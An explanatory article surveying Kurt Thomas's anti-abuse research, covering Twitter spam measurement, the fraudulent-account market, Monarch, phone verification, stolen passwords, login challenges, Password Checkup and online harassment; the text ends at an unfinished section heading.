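# Kurt Thomas: research on online abuse, from UC Berkeley to Google

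## Career, collaborators and awards

Kurt Thomas is a computer scientist who studies how criminals and harassers misuse online services, and what the companies that run them can do about it. He is a research scientist on Google's Security and Anti-Abuse Research team, according to his biography for Enigma 2022, a conference run by the computing association USENIX. Thomas finished a doctorate at UC Berkeley in 2013 and also worked at Twitter. His early papers are mostly about spam and fraud. Later ones are about the people targeted by online abuse, and some of the most recent are about the weaknesses of AI systems.

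A bibliography page for Kurt Thomas lists at least 60 papers published between 2010 and 2025. He wrote almost all of them with co-authors, sometimes ten or more.

### What anti-abuse research is

In this field, abuse means harmful use of an online service, such as spam, fraud, account theft or harassment, and anti-abuse is the work of preventing it. Much of this work differs from older kinds of computer security because abusers often use the service's features as designed. A spammer with a thousand email accounts signs up and sends messages the same way everyone else does, so there may be no faulty code for an engineer to repair. The defender has to tell harmful uses of a feature from ordinary ones, and on a large service has to do it for millions of accounts.

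Much online abuse relies on fraudulent accounts. People register these accounts, usually in bulk with software, to abuse or sell them. Sellers trade them in the underground economy, the markets where criminals buy and sell the goods and services needed for abuse, commonly including stolen passwords. In his dissertation, *The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse* (2013), Thomas stressed how these markets help buyers. A scammer does not need to know how to get past a sign-up check, because the seller of the account has already done so.

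Defenders do much of their sorting with classifiers, which are programs that put items into categories, such as spam and not spam, usually after learning from examples that people have labelled. A classifier might score a new account based on how fast the sign-up form was completed and how many other accounts share its network address. The service flags the account if the score is above a cut-off.

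Precision and recall measure how well a classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, and recall is the share of all bad items that the classifier flags. Suppose a classifier flags 100 accounts, of which 90 are fake, and misses 30 other fakes. Its precision is 90/100, or 90%, and its recall is 90 out of 120 total fakes, or 75%.

The two kinds of error hurt different people. Ten of the flagged accounts belong to genuine users, who may be locked out, while the 30 missed fakes go on to bother everybody else. Raising the cut-off will usually spare some of the ten but miss more fakes. Accuracy alone doesn't show any of this. If those 120 fakes were among a million accounts, a program that flagged nothing would be right 99.988% of the time.

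Good figures can also mislead because attackers adapt. Google Research's page of Thomas's publications includes two papers on Magika, a program that recognises file types. Gmail uses it to send each suspicious file to the right malware detector. The paper that introduced Magika reports average precision and recall above 99%. A team that included Thomas then found that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled it in 90% of cases. After they hardened it, an attacker with ample resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed only 20% of the time. Gmail has since adopted that defence.

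### Education and posts

Thomas earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer engineering at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, according to his profile on The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts. The profile also lists internships at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), a research institute in Berkeley, but gives no dates for any of them.

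His first three papers appeared in 2010. One is about privacy on social networks when a post concerns more than one person. Another describes Koobface, a network of infected computers that spread through social media, and the third is about spam on Twitter.

Vern Paxson chaired Thomas's dissertation committee at Berkeley, and Dawn Song and Brian Carver were its other members. In the dissertation, Thomas used Twitter as a case study and argued that companies should target the supply of fake accounts rather than each scam the accounts make possible. According to The Org, he also held a position at Twitter, where he developed classifiers to detect abusive behaviour. He continued to write papers about Twitter until at least 2014, when he and three co-authors published a study of account hijacking on the platform.

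Thomas was at Google by May 2015, though no public record shows exactly when he moved there. That month the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, honoured one of his papers, and its *Distinguished Papers* (2015) lists Google as his only affiliation. Slides from 2016 for *Cloak of Visibility*, a study by Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues of websites that show one page to security scanners and another to visitors, place him in "Anti-fraud and abuse research". By 2022 his USENIX biography placed him in Security and Anti-Abuse Research.

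Thomas is a research scientist at Google, where he has worked for about a decade. The Org lists him as a Senior Staff Research Scientist, which is plausible given his time there, but it is a secondary source, so his exact rank is uncertain. He is the first author of several of the best-known papers from Google's anti-abuse research team, which Elie Bursztein, a frequent co-author, founded and led.

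### Collaborators

Thomas wrote his Berkeley papers with a small group of collaborators. dblp, a database of computer science publications, lists Paxson and Chris Grier as co-authors of both the 2014 hijacking study and a 2013 paper on the trade in fraudulent accounts. Damon McCoy also co-wrote the 2013 paper. Paxson, Grier and McCoy all had posts at ICSI, where Thomas had been an intern.

Thomas kept working with his Berkeley collaborators after he moved to Google. *Ad Injection at Scale*, the paper honoured in 2015, has twelve authors, six affiliated with Google and six with UC Berkeley or ICSI. Bursztein, one of the Google authors, soon became his most regular collaborator. For 2016 and 2017, dblp lists joint papers by the two on recognising types of device, on fake business listings in Google Maps, and on Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. The Mirai paper has 19 authors. Paxson was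 still a co-author in 2017, on a study of stolen passwords.

From about 2019, Thomas's collaborators also included Sunny Consolvo, Patrick Gage Kelley and Tara Matthews, who study how people use technology and what they need from it, often by interviewing them. Matthews and Consolvo worked with him on a 2019 paper about women and digital abuse in South Asia. All three co-wrote *Millions of people are watching you* (Samermit, Turner and colleagues, 2023), which examined the safety needs of people who make online content for a living.

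A 2021 survey of research on hate and harassment brought together Thomas's old and new collaborators. dblp's *Kurt Thomas* lists 14 authors, with Thomas first and McCoy, Bursztein, Consolvo and Kelley among the others. McCoy had helped to study the account market eight years earlier, so Thomas was adding new skills to an existing group of crime researchers more than replacing it.

Another collaborator, Nicholas Carlini, studies how to attack machine learning systems. He was part of the team that fooled Magika, and he also worked with Thomas on a 2024 paper about poisoning the data used to train AI models.

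### Where the work appears

In computer science, conferences do much of what journals do in other fields. Reviewers select the papers, and publishing at one of a few leading conferences matters a great deal to a career. Security has several leading conferences, including the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (2024), or IEEE S&P, which dates from 1980 and is named after a professional society of engineers. The USENIX association, mentioned earlier, runs USENIX Security, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, runs the Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). All three cover the whole field, from cryptography to the measurement of real attacks, so they suited Thomas's work, which involved counting spam and buying fake accounts.

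CHI, the ACM's conference on human factors in computing, has a different audience from security conferences. Its papers are about how people experience technology, and interview studies that a cryptographer might find thin are ordinary evidence there. The smaller Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS) covers research that combines security and human factors.

The bibliography has no papers by Thomas at CHI or SOUPS before 2018, and five at each from 2018 to 2025. The first was a SOUPS paper on what people understand about data breaches, and the South Asian study followed at CHI a year later. This fits a move from measuring crime to studying its victims, although not all ten papers are about victims. A 2025 CHI paper, for instance, is about the executives in charge of security at large companies.

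Security conferences were also accepting a wider range of research. IEEE S&P published the harassment survey in 2021 and a framework for research on at-risk users (people more likely than most to be attacked, or to suffer more from an attack) in 2022. USENIX Security published studies of political campaigns, content creators and people facing sexual abuse that involves intimate images. Thomas also continued to measure crime. In 2024, at an Internet measurement conference, he and his co-authors published a study of cryptocurrency giveaway scams, in which a swindler promises to return double what the victim pays.

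### Awards

According to his USENIX biography, Thomas's work has received the IRTF Applied Networking Research Prize, the Facebook Internet Defense Prize and "multiple Distinguished Paper Awards" from IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and CHI, but the biography doesn't list the papers or years. Records from the awarding bodies supply most of these details and slightly change the biography's account.

The IRTF, the research arm of the body that develops Internet standards, awards the networking prize to a named author of a paper, along with $1,000, an invited talk and a travel grant. Eggert (2016), in *ANRP presentations at IETF-95*, announced Zakir Durumeric as a winner for *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, a 2015 study of how securely email travels between providers. Thomas was the seventh of its ten authors. The biography is right that the prize recognised his work, but he did not win it himself.

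Thomas and eight others shared the second prize of $60,000 in the 2020 Internet Defense Prize (Meta Research, *Facebook awards $200,000 to 2020 Internet Defense Prize winners at USENIX Security*, 2020). Their paper, *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), also won a Distinguished Paper Award at USENIX Security that year. The team followed phishing campaigns, which use fake websites to collect passwords, from the moment a site went up to its last victim.

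Over a year they recorded 4.8 million people who visited such pages. The average campaign ran for 21 hours from start to last victim, so a warning list that takes a day to add new pages will often be too late to protect visitors. At least 7.42% of visitors entered their details and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. A small group of very successful campaigns accounted for 89.13% of all victims.

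Thomas was first author on two of the other honoured papers. *Ad Injection at Scale*, about software that inserts its own advertisements into the web pages people visit, was the Distinguished Practical Paper at IEEE S&P in 2015. USENIX's *Best Papers* list includes an eleven-person team led by Thomas for 2019. That entry matches Thomas, Pullman and colleagues' *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (2019), about a tool that warns people when a password they use has leaked. Bursztein's website lists the paper with a distinguished paper award.

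The CHI award, also from 2019, went to the South Asian study, on which Thomas was the fifth of ten authors. SIGCHI's *CHI 2019 Best Papers & Honourable Mentions* (2019) lists the study among 29 winners, and the conference calls the award "Best Paper" rather than "distinguished".

Thomas has four paper awards with a known title and year, two from USENIX Security and one each from IEEE S&P and CHI. The word "multiple" in the biography may refer to these four together or include others. The symposium's *Awards* (2021) does not list the harassment survey among the winners, though it would have been a natural candidate at IEEE S&P that year. If Thomas has a second award from IEEE S&P or CHI, its paper and year are unknown.

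## Stopping spam by disrupting the market behind it

A spammer on a social network needs accounts to post from, a way to reach people, and a way to make money from those who respond. In *The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse*, Thomas argued that defenders were focusing too much on the second of these. On Twitter, spammers could mention strangers by name, add a popular hashtag (a topic label that people search for) to an advertisement, or follow thousands of users, hoping some would follow back. Whenever Twitter blocked one method, spammers switched to another, and each new feature gave them more methods to try.

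Spammers had fewer alternatives at the first and last steps. Many bought their accounts, and many earned their money through affiliate programs, businesses that pay outsiders a commission for bringing in customers. The business runs the shop and takes the payments, so the spammer only has to advertise. Thomas called this paid infrastructure "a fundamental weak point of abuse" and wanted defenders to concentrate on it.

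### Measuring spam on Twitter

Two large measurements led Thomas to this approach. The first, which he and his co-authors published in 2010 as *@spam*, covered a month early that year. They collected over 200 million tweets, followed 25 million links to their final destinations, and checked those against blacklists of known harmful sites. About 8% of the links led to scams, phishing or malware, and nearly all of those led to scams. The figure is probably too low, since 26% of the links in a random sample checked by hand led to spam.

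Blacklists were also too slow. About 90% of clicks on a spam link came within two days of its appearance on Twitter, but most spam tweets went out 4 to 20 days before a blacklist flagged their links. Spammers could also hide a blacklisted site behind a link shortener, a service that replaces a long web address with a short one. Twitter already screened links against Google's blacklist, but 39% of the distinct phishing and malware links got past it this way.

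The second measurement, *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (Thomas, Grier, Paxson and Song, 2011), started from accounts instead of links. The team collected 1.8 billion tweets over seven months, then looked up which senders Twitter had since suspended. They found 1.1 million suspended accounts, and of 100 that they checked by hand, 93 belonged to spammers.

In a sample of 100,000 spam accounts that Twitter caught, it suspended 77% within a day of their first tweet and 92% within three days. But these figures leave out the spammers it missed. The team checked 200 accounts that were still active and found that 12 belonged to spammers, which suggests that Twitter was catching only about 37% of spam accounts that posted links. Because the team checked so few active accounts, the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 55%.

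The suspensions didn't stop the larger campaigns either. Five of them together used 145,000 accounts and sent about a fifth of the spam in the data. The largest lasted six months and used 124,000 accounts, which its operators had registered in bulk, sometimes months before using them. Another advertised a single Amazon link over the holiday season from 848 accounts, and as Twitter suspended accounts, the spammers replaced them from a stockpile. A third, which sold pharmaceuticals, ran for only one day, mostly on accounts that were almost a year old.

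This is good evidence for the part of the thesis about accounts. Losing an account barely hurts a spammer who has thousands more in reserve, so it makes sense to go after the reserve. The part about affiliate programs is less straightforward, because three of the five campaigns sent people to ordinary products on Amazon and earned commission from Amazon's own affiliate program. Nobody could shut that program down as a criminal enterprise, although Amazon could refuse to pay the spammers.

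The two studies' results also differ on where spam accounts came from. In the first, 84% seemed to be hijacked, while in the second most were fraudulent. Thomas attributed the difference to the first study's reliance on blacklists to find spam, since blacklists contained only 8% of the links that the suspended accounts posted. Still, cutting off the supply of fraudulent accounts would not stop spam from hijacked ones.

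The account market had customers besides spammers. After Russia's parliamentary election in December 2011, supporters and opponents of the government argued about the result on Twitter. Over two days, 25,860 fraudulent accounts posted 440,793 tweets under the hashtags both sides were using, about a third of all tweets from accounts in the discussion. Many of these tweets were gibberish, with partisan jeers mixed in.

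In *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, Thomas, Grier and Paxson traced the attackers' accounts through patterns in their names and email addresses. The same patterns appeared in 975,283 Twitter accounts, 80% of which had no tweets, friends or followers. The attackers had used only about 3% of these, so they had probably bought their accounts from a bulk seller that also supplied ordinary spammers. The evidence is circumstantial, and the paper does not identify the attackers. But blocking the seller's registrations would have stopped these tweets, which a filter looking for pill advertisements would have missed.

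Twitter's default search gave some protection without any action against the market. It favoured popular posts and posts from people close to the searcher, and it returned 53% fewer of the attackers' tweets than a search for the newest posts did.

### Monarch: checking links before people click

Thomas proposed two defences, one for each end of the business. The first was Monarch, a system for checking links as people post them.

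A service such as Twitter sends each new link to Monarch, which opens it in a modified copy of the Firefox browser. The browser records every redirect, the text of the final page, any pop-up windows, and every other address it contacts to load the page. Monarch then looks up which computers host the site and where they are. Spammers change web addresses often but tend to keep the same hosts, and shops that belong to one affiliate program share much of their page code, so these details can reveal a spam site before it appears on any blacklist.

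Next, Monarch turns the record into features, mostly yes-or-no facts such as whether a certain word appears on the page. Its classifier, a logistic regression, has a weight for each feature, positive if the feature points to spam and negative if it points the other way. Monarch adds up the weights for the page and flags the link if the total is above zero.

The weights come from training on links that the researchers had already labelled. The training program looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

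Σ log(1 + e^(−y·s)) + λ Σ |w|

Here s is a link's total score, y is +1 for spam and −1 for anything else, and w stands for each weight. A spam link that scores +3 adds about 0.05 to the first part, while one that scores −3 adds about 3.05, so the first part penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The second part adds a penalty for every weight that is not zero, and λ sets how large that penalty is. This pushes useless weights to zero, which cut the number of features from nearly 50 million to 98,900.

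On a test set that was half spam, Monarch classified 90.78% of links correctly. It flagged 0.87% of the harmless links and missed 17.6% of the spam. The researchers chose this tradeoff by training Monarch on four harmless links for every spam link. When they trained it on equal numbers of each, accuracy rose to 94.14%, but it flagged 4.23% of harmless links.

If a service received 15 million links a day and 8% were spam, a false positive rate of 0.87% would mean that Monarch flagged about 120,000 harmless links a day, roughly one in nine of all the links it flagged. The true rate may be lower, because some of the links counted as harmless in the test were probably spam that the blacklists had missed. The researchers suggested a slower second check for flagged links but did not build one.

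The running costs were more encouraging. The researchers estimated that checking about 15 million links a day, enough for Twitter at the time, would cost $22,751 a month. A typical link took 5.54 seconds to check.

But Monarch needed fresh examples from each service it protected. A version trained on Twitter spam missed 88% of email spam, and one trained on email missed 99% of Twitter spam. Spammers could also learn to recognise Monarch's browser and show it a harmless page. Like a spam filter, Monarch makes it harder for affiliate programs to find customers by blocking links, but it leaves the programs in business.

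### Buying from the account sellers

For the second defence, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues studied the market itself. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), they tracked 27 merchants over ten months and, with Twitter's permission, bought accounts from them. They found the merchants through search engines, hacker forums and freelance sites, placed 144 orders, and received 121,027 accounts. Boing Boing put the total cost at $5,000.

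Accounts cost between 1 and 20 cents each, with a median of 4 cents, and merchants filled 70% of orders within a day. Some merchants were dishonest with their customers, including one who tried to sell the team the same 1,000 accounts three times.

The merchants had a way around each of Twitter's sign-up checks. They spread registrations over thousands of network addresses around the world, which probably belonged to infected computers. They confirmed 77% of the accounts by email, using throwaway addresses that sold for about half a cent each. When Twitter demanded a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software, 92% of their attempts failed, but they made so many that this didn't matter much. They kept the accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed dormant, because it was mainly looking for spam and these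 accounts had not sent any.

What gave the merchants away was that their software had to invent names. A merchant at accs.biz, for example, sold one account in the name of Wendy Hunt, with the username WendyHunt5, and another in the name of Kristina Levy, with the username KristinaLevy6. Neither looks odd by itself. The researchers' program found the pattern in four steps:

1. It reduces each name to its shape. "Wendy Hunt" becomes a capital, some small letters, a space, a capital and more small letters. "WendyHunt5" has no space and ends in a digit.
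2. It splits the names into parts and looks for repeats. The name gives "wendy" and "hunt", and the username gives "wendy", "hunt" and "5", so the first two parts match in order. The same is true of Kristina Levy.
3. It groups a merchant's accounts that have the same shapes, the same repeats and the same email provider, in this case Hotmail. It ignores groups of fewer than ten.
4. It sets limits on length. Going by these two accounts, the first name has five to eight letters and the surname has four.

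Many real people would fit that description, so the researchers also looked at how quickly the sign-up form was submitted, which browser the software identified itself as, and which optional steps it skipped. One merchant's software completed the form in a second or less.

The team ran the classifier on a year of Twitter registrations, and it flagged several million accounts. They checked 4,800 of these by hand and estimated its precision at 99.99%. Its recall was 95%, but this was measured on the purchased accounts it had learned from, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier detects accounts from sellers outside the 27.

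In a typical active month, these merchants registered 10–20% of all the accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam. The team estimated the merchants' revenue at $127,000 to $459,000 over the ten months, based on the number of flagged accounts that had come into use and each merchant's lowest and highest prices.

Given both results, disrupting the market looks like a less complete solution than the thesis suggests. Most spam accounts came from other sources. The largest spam operations had revenue of tens of millions of dollars, far more than the merchants earned, so the merchants' best customers could probably have paid much more than 4 cents an account.

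### After the mass suspension

Twitter then used the classifier to suspend an estimated 95% of the merchants' accounts, including many already sold. Owners appealed only 0.08% of the suspensions, and Twitter judged 93% of the appeals to be fraudulent. Few real users seem to have lost their accounts, although some may have given up without appealing.

The team immediately placed 16 new orders with the ten merchants they thought had the largest stockpiles. Of the 14,067 accounts they received, 90% were already suspended on arrival. "All of the stock got suspended", one merchant told them, and another posted a notice that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Yet prices did not rise noticeably, and deliveries did not slow.

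Two weeks later the team bought another 6,879 accounts, and 46% worked on delivery, up from 10%.

Although account prices held steady, the suspension may have raised the real price of a working account tenfold. At 4 cents an account, with 90% of them not working and no replacements, each working account cost about 40 cents. Two weeks later, that had fallen to about 9 cents.

The recovery was foreseeable, since Thomas warned in the dissertation that the classifier was "not meant to sustain accuracy in an adversarial setting". The team had designed it to examine past registrations, which merchants could no longer change. A merchant could evade it by generating names for new accounts differently. Several merchants had already changed their patterns at about the same time, in October and January, probably because of an update to software they shared.

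Thomas concluded that lasting disruption would require Twitter to catch fraudulent accounts at signup and make each registration more expensive. This is a more modest position than his original thesis. Twitter had shown that it could wipe out the merchants' stock of accounts, but the merchants could replace it quickly, and preventing that would mean the same kind of continual contest he had hoped to escape.

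### Raising the price of an account

Some evidence already suggested that sign-up checks could raise prices. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for those without. Phone verification appeared to raise prices much more. Merchants advertised Facebook accounts for 10 cents each without it and 45 cents to $1.50 with it.

After moving to Google, Thomas studied phone verification there with a team that included Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, in *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014). They bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months and, with Google's help, examined a random sample of 300,000 more. According to slides by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, human workers would solve 1,000 CAPTCHAs for 70 cents and 1,000 Yahoo email accounts cost $8, but phone verification made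 an account 10 to 100 times more expensive.

The sellers found cheaper numbers by making heavy use of free internet-calling services and short-lived phone numbers from India and elsewhere. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* describes the free services as effectively undermining phone verification. The check costs an attacker only as much as the cheapest number the company accepts, so the company has to keep monitoring where the numbers come from.

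### From Twitter spam to online crime in general

*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (2015), by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, extended the argument to for-profit online crime in general. It divided the underground economy into profit centres, which bring in money from victims, and support centres, which sell tools and services to other criminals.

Their main example is a spammer who wants to sell replica handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys accounts from a merchant, who has already paid others for network addresses, CAPTCHA solutions and phone verification. Separate suppliers provide the web address and the hosting. An affiliate program takes the order, processes the victim's credit card and arranges for a manufacturer to send the bag, and the spammer gets a share of the sale. The business depends on each of these suppliers.

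On this view, the best target is the supplier that is hardest to replace. Support centres survive only if money from victims eventually reaches them, so cutting off payments could hurt everyone in the chain. The Twitter experiment suggests that fraudulent accounts are a worse target, because merchants could make new ones within two weeks.

In his dissertation, Thomas had wanted defenders to concentrate on the market rather than on each scam. In the 2015 paper, he and his co-authors objected to "solely focusing on protecting users and systems", and wanted companies to disrupt the market as well. This more cautious position is easier to justify, given how fast the account sellers had recovered.

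Thomas and his colleagues left open how many criminals buy their tools instead of making them. Researchers mostly see the ones who advertise, and may miss cautious groups that do everything themselves. Even the advertisers were becoming harder to watch. Some forums had started to interview new members and ask for references, and a few were reportedly marking their pages to trace leaks. Such precautions could make it harder to repeat the 2013 study, which depended on merchants who would sell a thousand accounts to a stranger.

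## From protecting accounts to protecting people

Spammers who lose their fraudulent accounts can still hijack real ones. In *Consequences of Connectivity*, Thomas, Li and colleagues (2014) examined 8.7 billion tweets from 2013 and found that criminals had taken over the accounts of about 14 million Twitter users. These hijacked accounts sent 81 million spam tweets, nearly twice as many as the fraudulent accounts in the same data. The study covered only large campaigns and tweets with links, but shutting down the market for fraudulent accounts would have left most of the spam it measured in place.

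To tell hijacked accounts from fraudulent ones, the team grouped tweets that shared similar text or the same link, then checked what later happened to the tweets and accounts. The owner or Twitter usually deletes tweets that criminals post from a real person's account, whereas Twitter tends to suspend accounts that spammers registered themselves. A classifier that relied mainly on this difference sorted the groups with 99.4% accuracy.

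Most of the hijacking seemed to spread between friends, through phishing links and malware sent from accounts that people trusted. A user who followed one hijacked account had a 0.1% chance of being hijacked in the same campaign, and a user who followed 20 had a 1% chance. The hijacking spread slowly compared with computer worms. Only 30% of victims lost their accounts on the first day of an outbreak, so stopping each outbreak within 24 hours could have spared the other 70%.

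Most hijackings lasted a single day, yet 21% of victims never tweeted again, compared with 3% of a random sample of users. Thomas and colleagues cautioned that this was only a correlation. The victims had been less active than other users before the hijackings, so some might have left Twitter anyway.

### Where stolen passwords come from

At Google, Thomas could compare the ways criminals obtain passwords. *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (2017), by Thomas, Li and colleagues, reported on a year of monitoring. They collected 1.9 billion usernames and passwords from data breaches, and identified 12.4 million potential victims of phishing and 788,000 potential victims of keyloggers, programs that record what a person types.

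The phishing count came from emails sent by phishing kits, the ready-made packages many phishers use to build a fake login page. A kit emails each stolen password to the criminal running the page. Most of the addresses in the kits were Gmail addresses, so the team worked out the standard wording of these emails and had Gmail's abuse filters count the messages that matched. This missed any kit the team had no copy of, so the true number is higher.

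Many of the stolen passwords no longer worked or had never belonged to a Google account. Among Google users in the data, the stolen password matched the current Google password for 6.9% of breach victims, 11.9% of keylogger victims and 24.8% of phishing victims. The keylogger figure is based on only 1,616 people.

Even when a stolen password still worked, the risk of hijacking depended on how the criminal had got it. Compared with a random Google user, the odds of being hijacked (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were about 12 times as high for victims of a breach, 39 times for victims of a keylogger and 463 times for victims of phishing. Thomas and colleagues attributed part of this gap to the other information that phishing kits collect. Google challenges logins from unfamiliar places and devices, and 83% of the kits recorded the victim's location, which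 helps a criminal imitate the victim. Passwords from a breach usually come without such details, and many of the passwords were also several years old.

Breaches still exposed far more people than phishing did, yielding 52 million working Google passwords, about 90 times as many. Google made all the affected users choose new passwords.

### Stopping a thief who has the password

When a login looks suspicious, Google asks for a second proof of identity, which it calls a challenge. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) measured how often each type of challenge stopped a real hijacker. Their data covered 300,000 attempts by bots, about 51,000 by phishers and 453 by attackers targeting a particular person.

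| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "Yes" on a registered phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Enter a code from a text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Enter a code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
| Name the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% (±26 points) |
| Give the phone number on file | 100% (±16 points) | 26% | 50% (±20 points) |
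| Say where the last login took place | 100% (±28 points) | 10% | Too few cases |

Questions about personal facts worked poorly against phishers because victims had often typed the answers into the fake page along with the password. A text message was less effective than a prompt on the phone, possibly because the prompt shows where the login is coming from, which can alert the owner. Security keys, small devices that check the web address before they respond, stopped every attack in the data, though there were few cases and only two were targeted.

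The safer challenges were also harder for the real owners. In one experiment, Google gave randomly chosen challenges to people logging in from familiar devices. Only 35% passed the phone prompt, while 64% gave the correct phone number. These rates probably understate how many people could pass, since they could skip the challenge after five seconds. Over 97% of users who faced a challenge got into their accounts within a short time.

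### How Password Checkup works

A challenge protects accounts only on services that use one. Many smaller sites require only a password, and people reuse passwords, so a breach at one site can give attackers access to accounts at many others. Password Checkup, a browser extension that Google released in February 2019, warned people when they logged in with a username and password that had leaked.

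Thomas and colleagues designed a method for such a tool that avoids sending every login to Google, which would require users to trust Google with all their passwords. It also avoids sending the whole list of leaked logins to every browser, which would be slow and would give criminals the list. The method starts with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data that changes if the data changes at all.

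Google first computes a hash of each leaked username and password together. It then scrambles each hash with a secret key, *b*, and sorts the results into 65,536 groups according to the first two bytes of the original hash. When someone logs in to a website, the check takes four steps:

1. The browser computes the hash, *H*, of the username and password. It picks a new secret key, *a*, and uses it to scramble the hash into *H*ᵃ.
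2. It sends Google *H*ᵃ and the first two bytes of *H*. Google cannot undo the scrambling without *a*, which never leaves the browser.
3. Google scrambles *H*ᵃ again with its own key, giving *H*ᵃᵇ. It returns this along with every scrambled leaked hash in the group that the two bytes point to.
4. The browser removes its own key from *H*ᵃᵇ, which leaves *H*ᵇ. This works because the two keys can be removed in any order. If *H*ᵇ is in the list from Google, the login has leaked.

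The browser makes the final comparison, so Google does not learn the result from the check. The browser cannot read the rest of the list, because Google scrambled it with *b*. The two unscrambled bytes reveal some information, but the researchers estimated that each pair would match at least 357,000 of the username and password combinations in use worldwide.

That protection is weaker if Google already knows who is logging in, because it could try likely passwords for that username and rule out the ones whose hashes begin with different bytes. The hash is deliberately slow to compute, which slows guessing, but the researchers planned to switch to a safer version that takes the two bytes from a hash of the username alone. Those bytes reveal nothing about the password, but this version doubles the hashing work, and a typical check already took 8.5 seconds in the first version.

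In the first four weeks, nearly 670,000 people installed the extension, and it checked 21 million logins. Of those logins, 316,531, or 1.5%, used a leaked username and password. The rate was 0.3% on financial sites and 6.3% on entertainment sites. The overall rate is probably an underestimate, because the extension counted a leaked login only once but counted safe logins every time. People who install a security tool may also be more careful than most.

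Users changed the password after 26% of the warnings, and 94% of the new passwords were at least as strong as the old ones. They told the extension to ignore another 26% of the warnings, and did neither for the remaining half during the study. The study had no comparison group without warnings, so some users who changed their passwords might have done so anyway.

The extension reached only people who chose to install it. By March 2020, Google was building the feature into Chrome, according to Wright and Mooney's article for the security company Duo, *Protecting Accounts from Credential Stuffing* (2020).

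### When the attacker wants to cause harm

These defences work best against strangers. A violent partner may know the phone's PIN and tap "Yes" on the prompt, or may demand the new password after a breach warning. In *SoK: Hate, Harassment, and the Changing Landscape of Online Abuse* (2021), Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues argued that security researchers had mostly neglected attackers like this. They reviewed more than 150 research papers and news stories about people who use technology to frighten, humiliate or control someone.

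Their argument starts from the approach Thomas had helped develop against spam, which depends on cutting off the spammer's income. A harasser may need only one target and one ordinary account, and doesn't have to sell anything. Technical measures can therefore "merely address the symptoms of conflicts rooted in politics and culture".

This contrast is slightly overstated. The same paper mentions a community of developers who make "stalkerware", apps for secretly monitoring another person's phone. Disrupting suppliers like these could still help where abusers depend on them, but it wouldn't stop someone who sends threats from a normal account.

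Thomas and colleagues divided hate and harassment into seven classes based on what the attacker needs to succeed. They also compared most of these classes to crimes committed for profit.

| Class | What the attacker does | Similar crime for profit |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | Sends or posts insults, threats or sexual harassment | Spam |
| Content leakage | Exposes private material, such as a home address or intimate images | None given |
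| Overloading | Floods a person with messages or knocks their website offline | Attacks by networks of hijacked computers |
| False reporting | Makes false accusations, for example to send emergency responders to someone's home | None given |
| Impersonation | Poses as the person, for example on a dating site | Phishing |
| Surveillance | Monitors someone's phone, accounts or location | Keyloggers |
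| Lockout and control | Shuts someone out of their accounts or tampers with devices in their home | Ransomware |

The classes call for different defences. A company can filter toxic messages, but covert surveillance may involve no message. To counter surveillance, the paper suggested showing an alert whenever an app uses the camera or location, and making shared access to a person's location expire unless that person renews it. To limit the damage from a hijacked account, a service could wait several days before exporting all the account's email, to give the owner time to notice.

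Some harm needs very little technical skill. One survivor of partner violence said her abuser deleted replies to her job applications so that she would have less money. To the email provider, those deletions would look like ordinary use of the account.

Thomas presented the case alone at the Enigma conference in February 2022, in a talk titled *Rethinking "Security" in an Era of Online Hate and Harassment*. He said in the abstract that most protections "narrowly focus on for-profit cybercrime" (Thomas, 2022). He objected mainly to which attackers existing tools were designed to stop, and he connected the new threats to established security principles to show where those tools might help.

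### How common harassment is

The 2021 paper also reported a 2016–2018 survey of 50,000 people in 22 countries, in which 48% said they had experienced some form of online hate or harassment. That figure covers a wide range of experiences, including unwanted explicit content (19%) and being "insulted or treated unkindly" (16%). A quarter reported something the researchers classed as severe, such as stalking (7%) or the hijacking of an account by someone they knew (6%).

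The share of people who reported any harassment ranged from 20% in Japan to 72% in Kenya. In the 15 countries where the researchers could safely ask about LGBTQ+ identity, 60% of LGBTQ+ people reported harassment, compared with 41% of others. The odds of reporting harassment were four times as high for people aged 18 to 24 as for people over 65, after adjusting for country, social media use and several other factors. Men and women reported harassment at similar rates overall, but women reported more sexual harassment and stalking, and men more physical threats.

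Outside the United States, the participants came from volunteer panels, which in poorer countries tend to overrepresent people who live in cities. The survey also covered only whether something had ever happened to a person, not how often it happened or how badly it affected them.

In the 12 countries with data for both 2016 and 2018, the share of people affected rose from 45% to 49%, and adjusting for changes in who took part did not remove the increase. Thomas and colleagues concluded that incidents were increasing. But because the question also covered earlier years, someone who received threats in 2012 would answer yes in both surveys, so the total could rise even if the amount of harassment each year stayed the same.

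### People disagree about what is toxic

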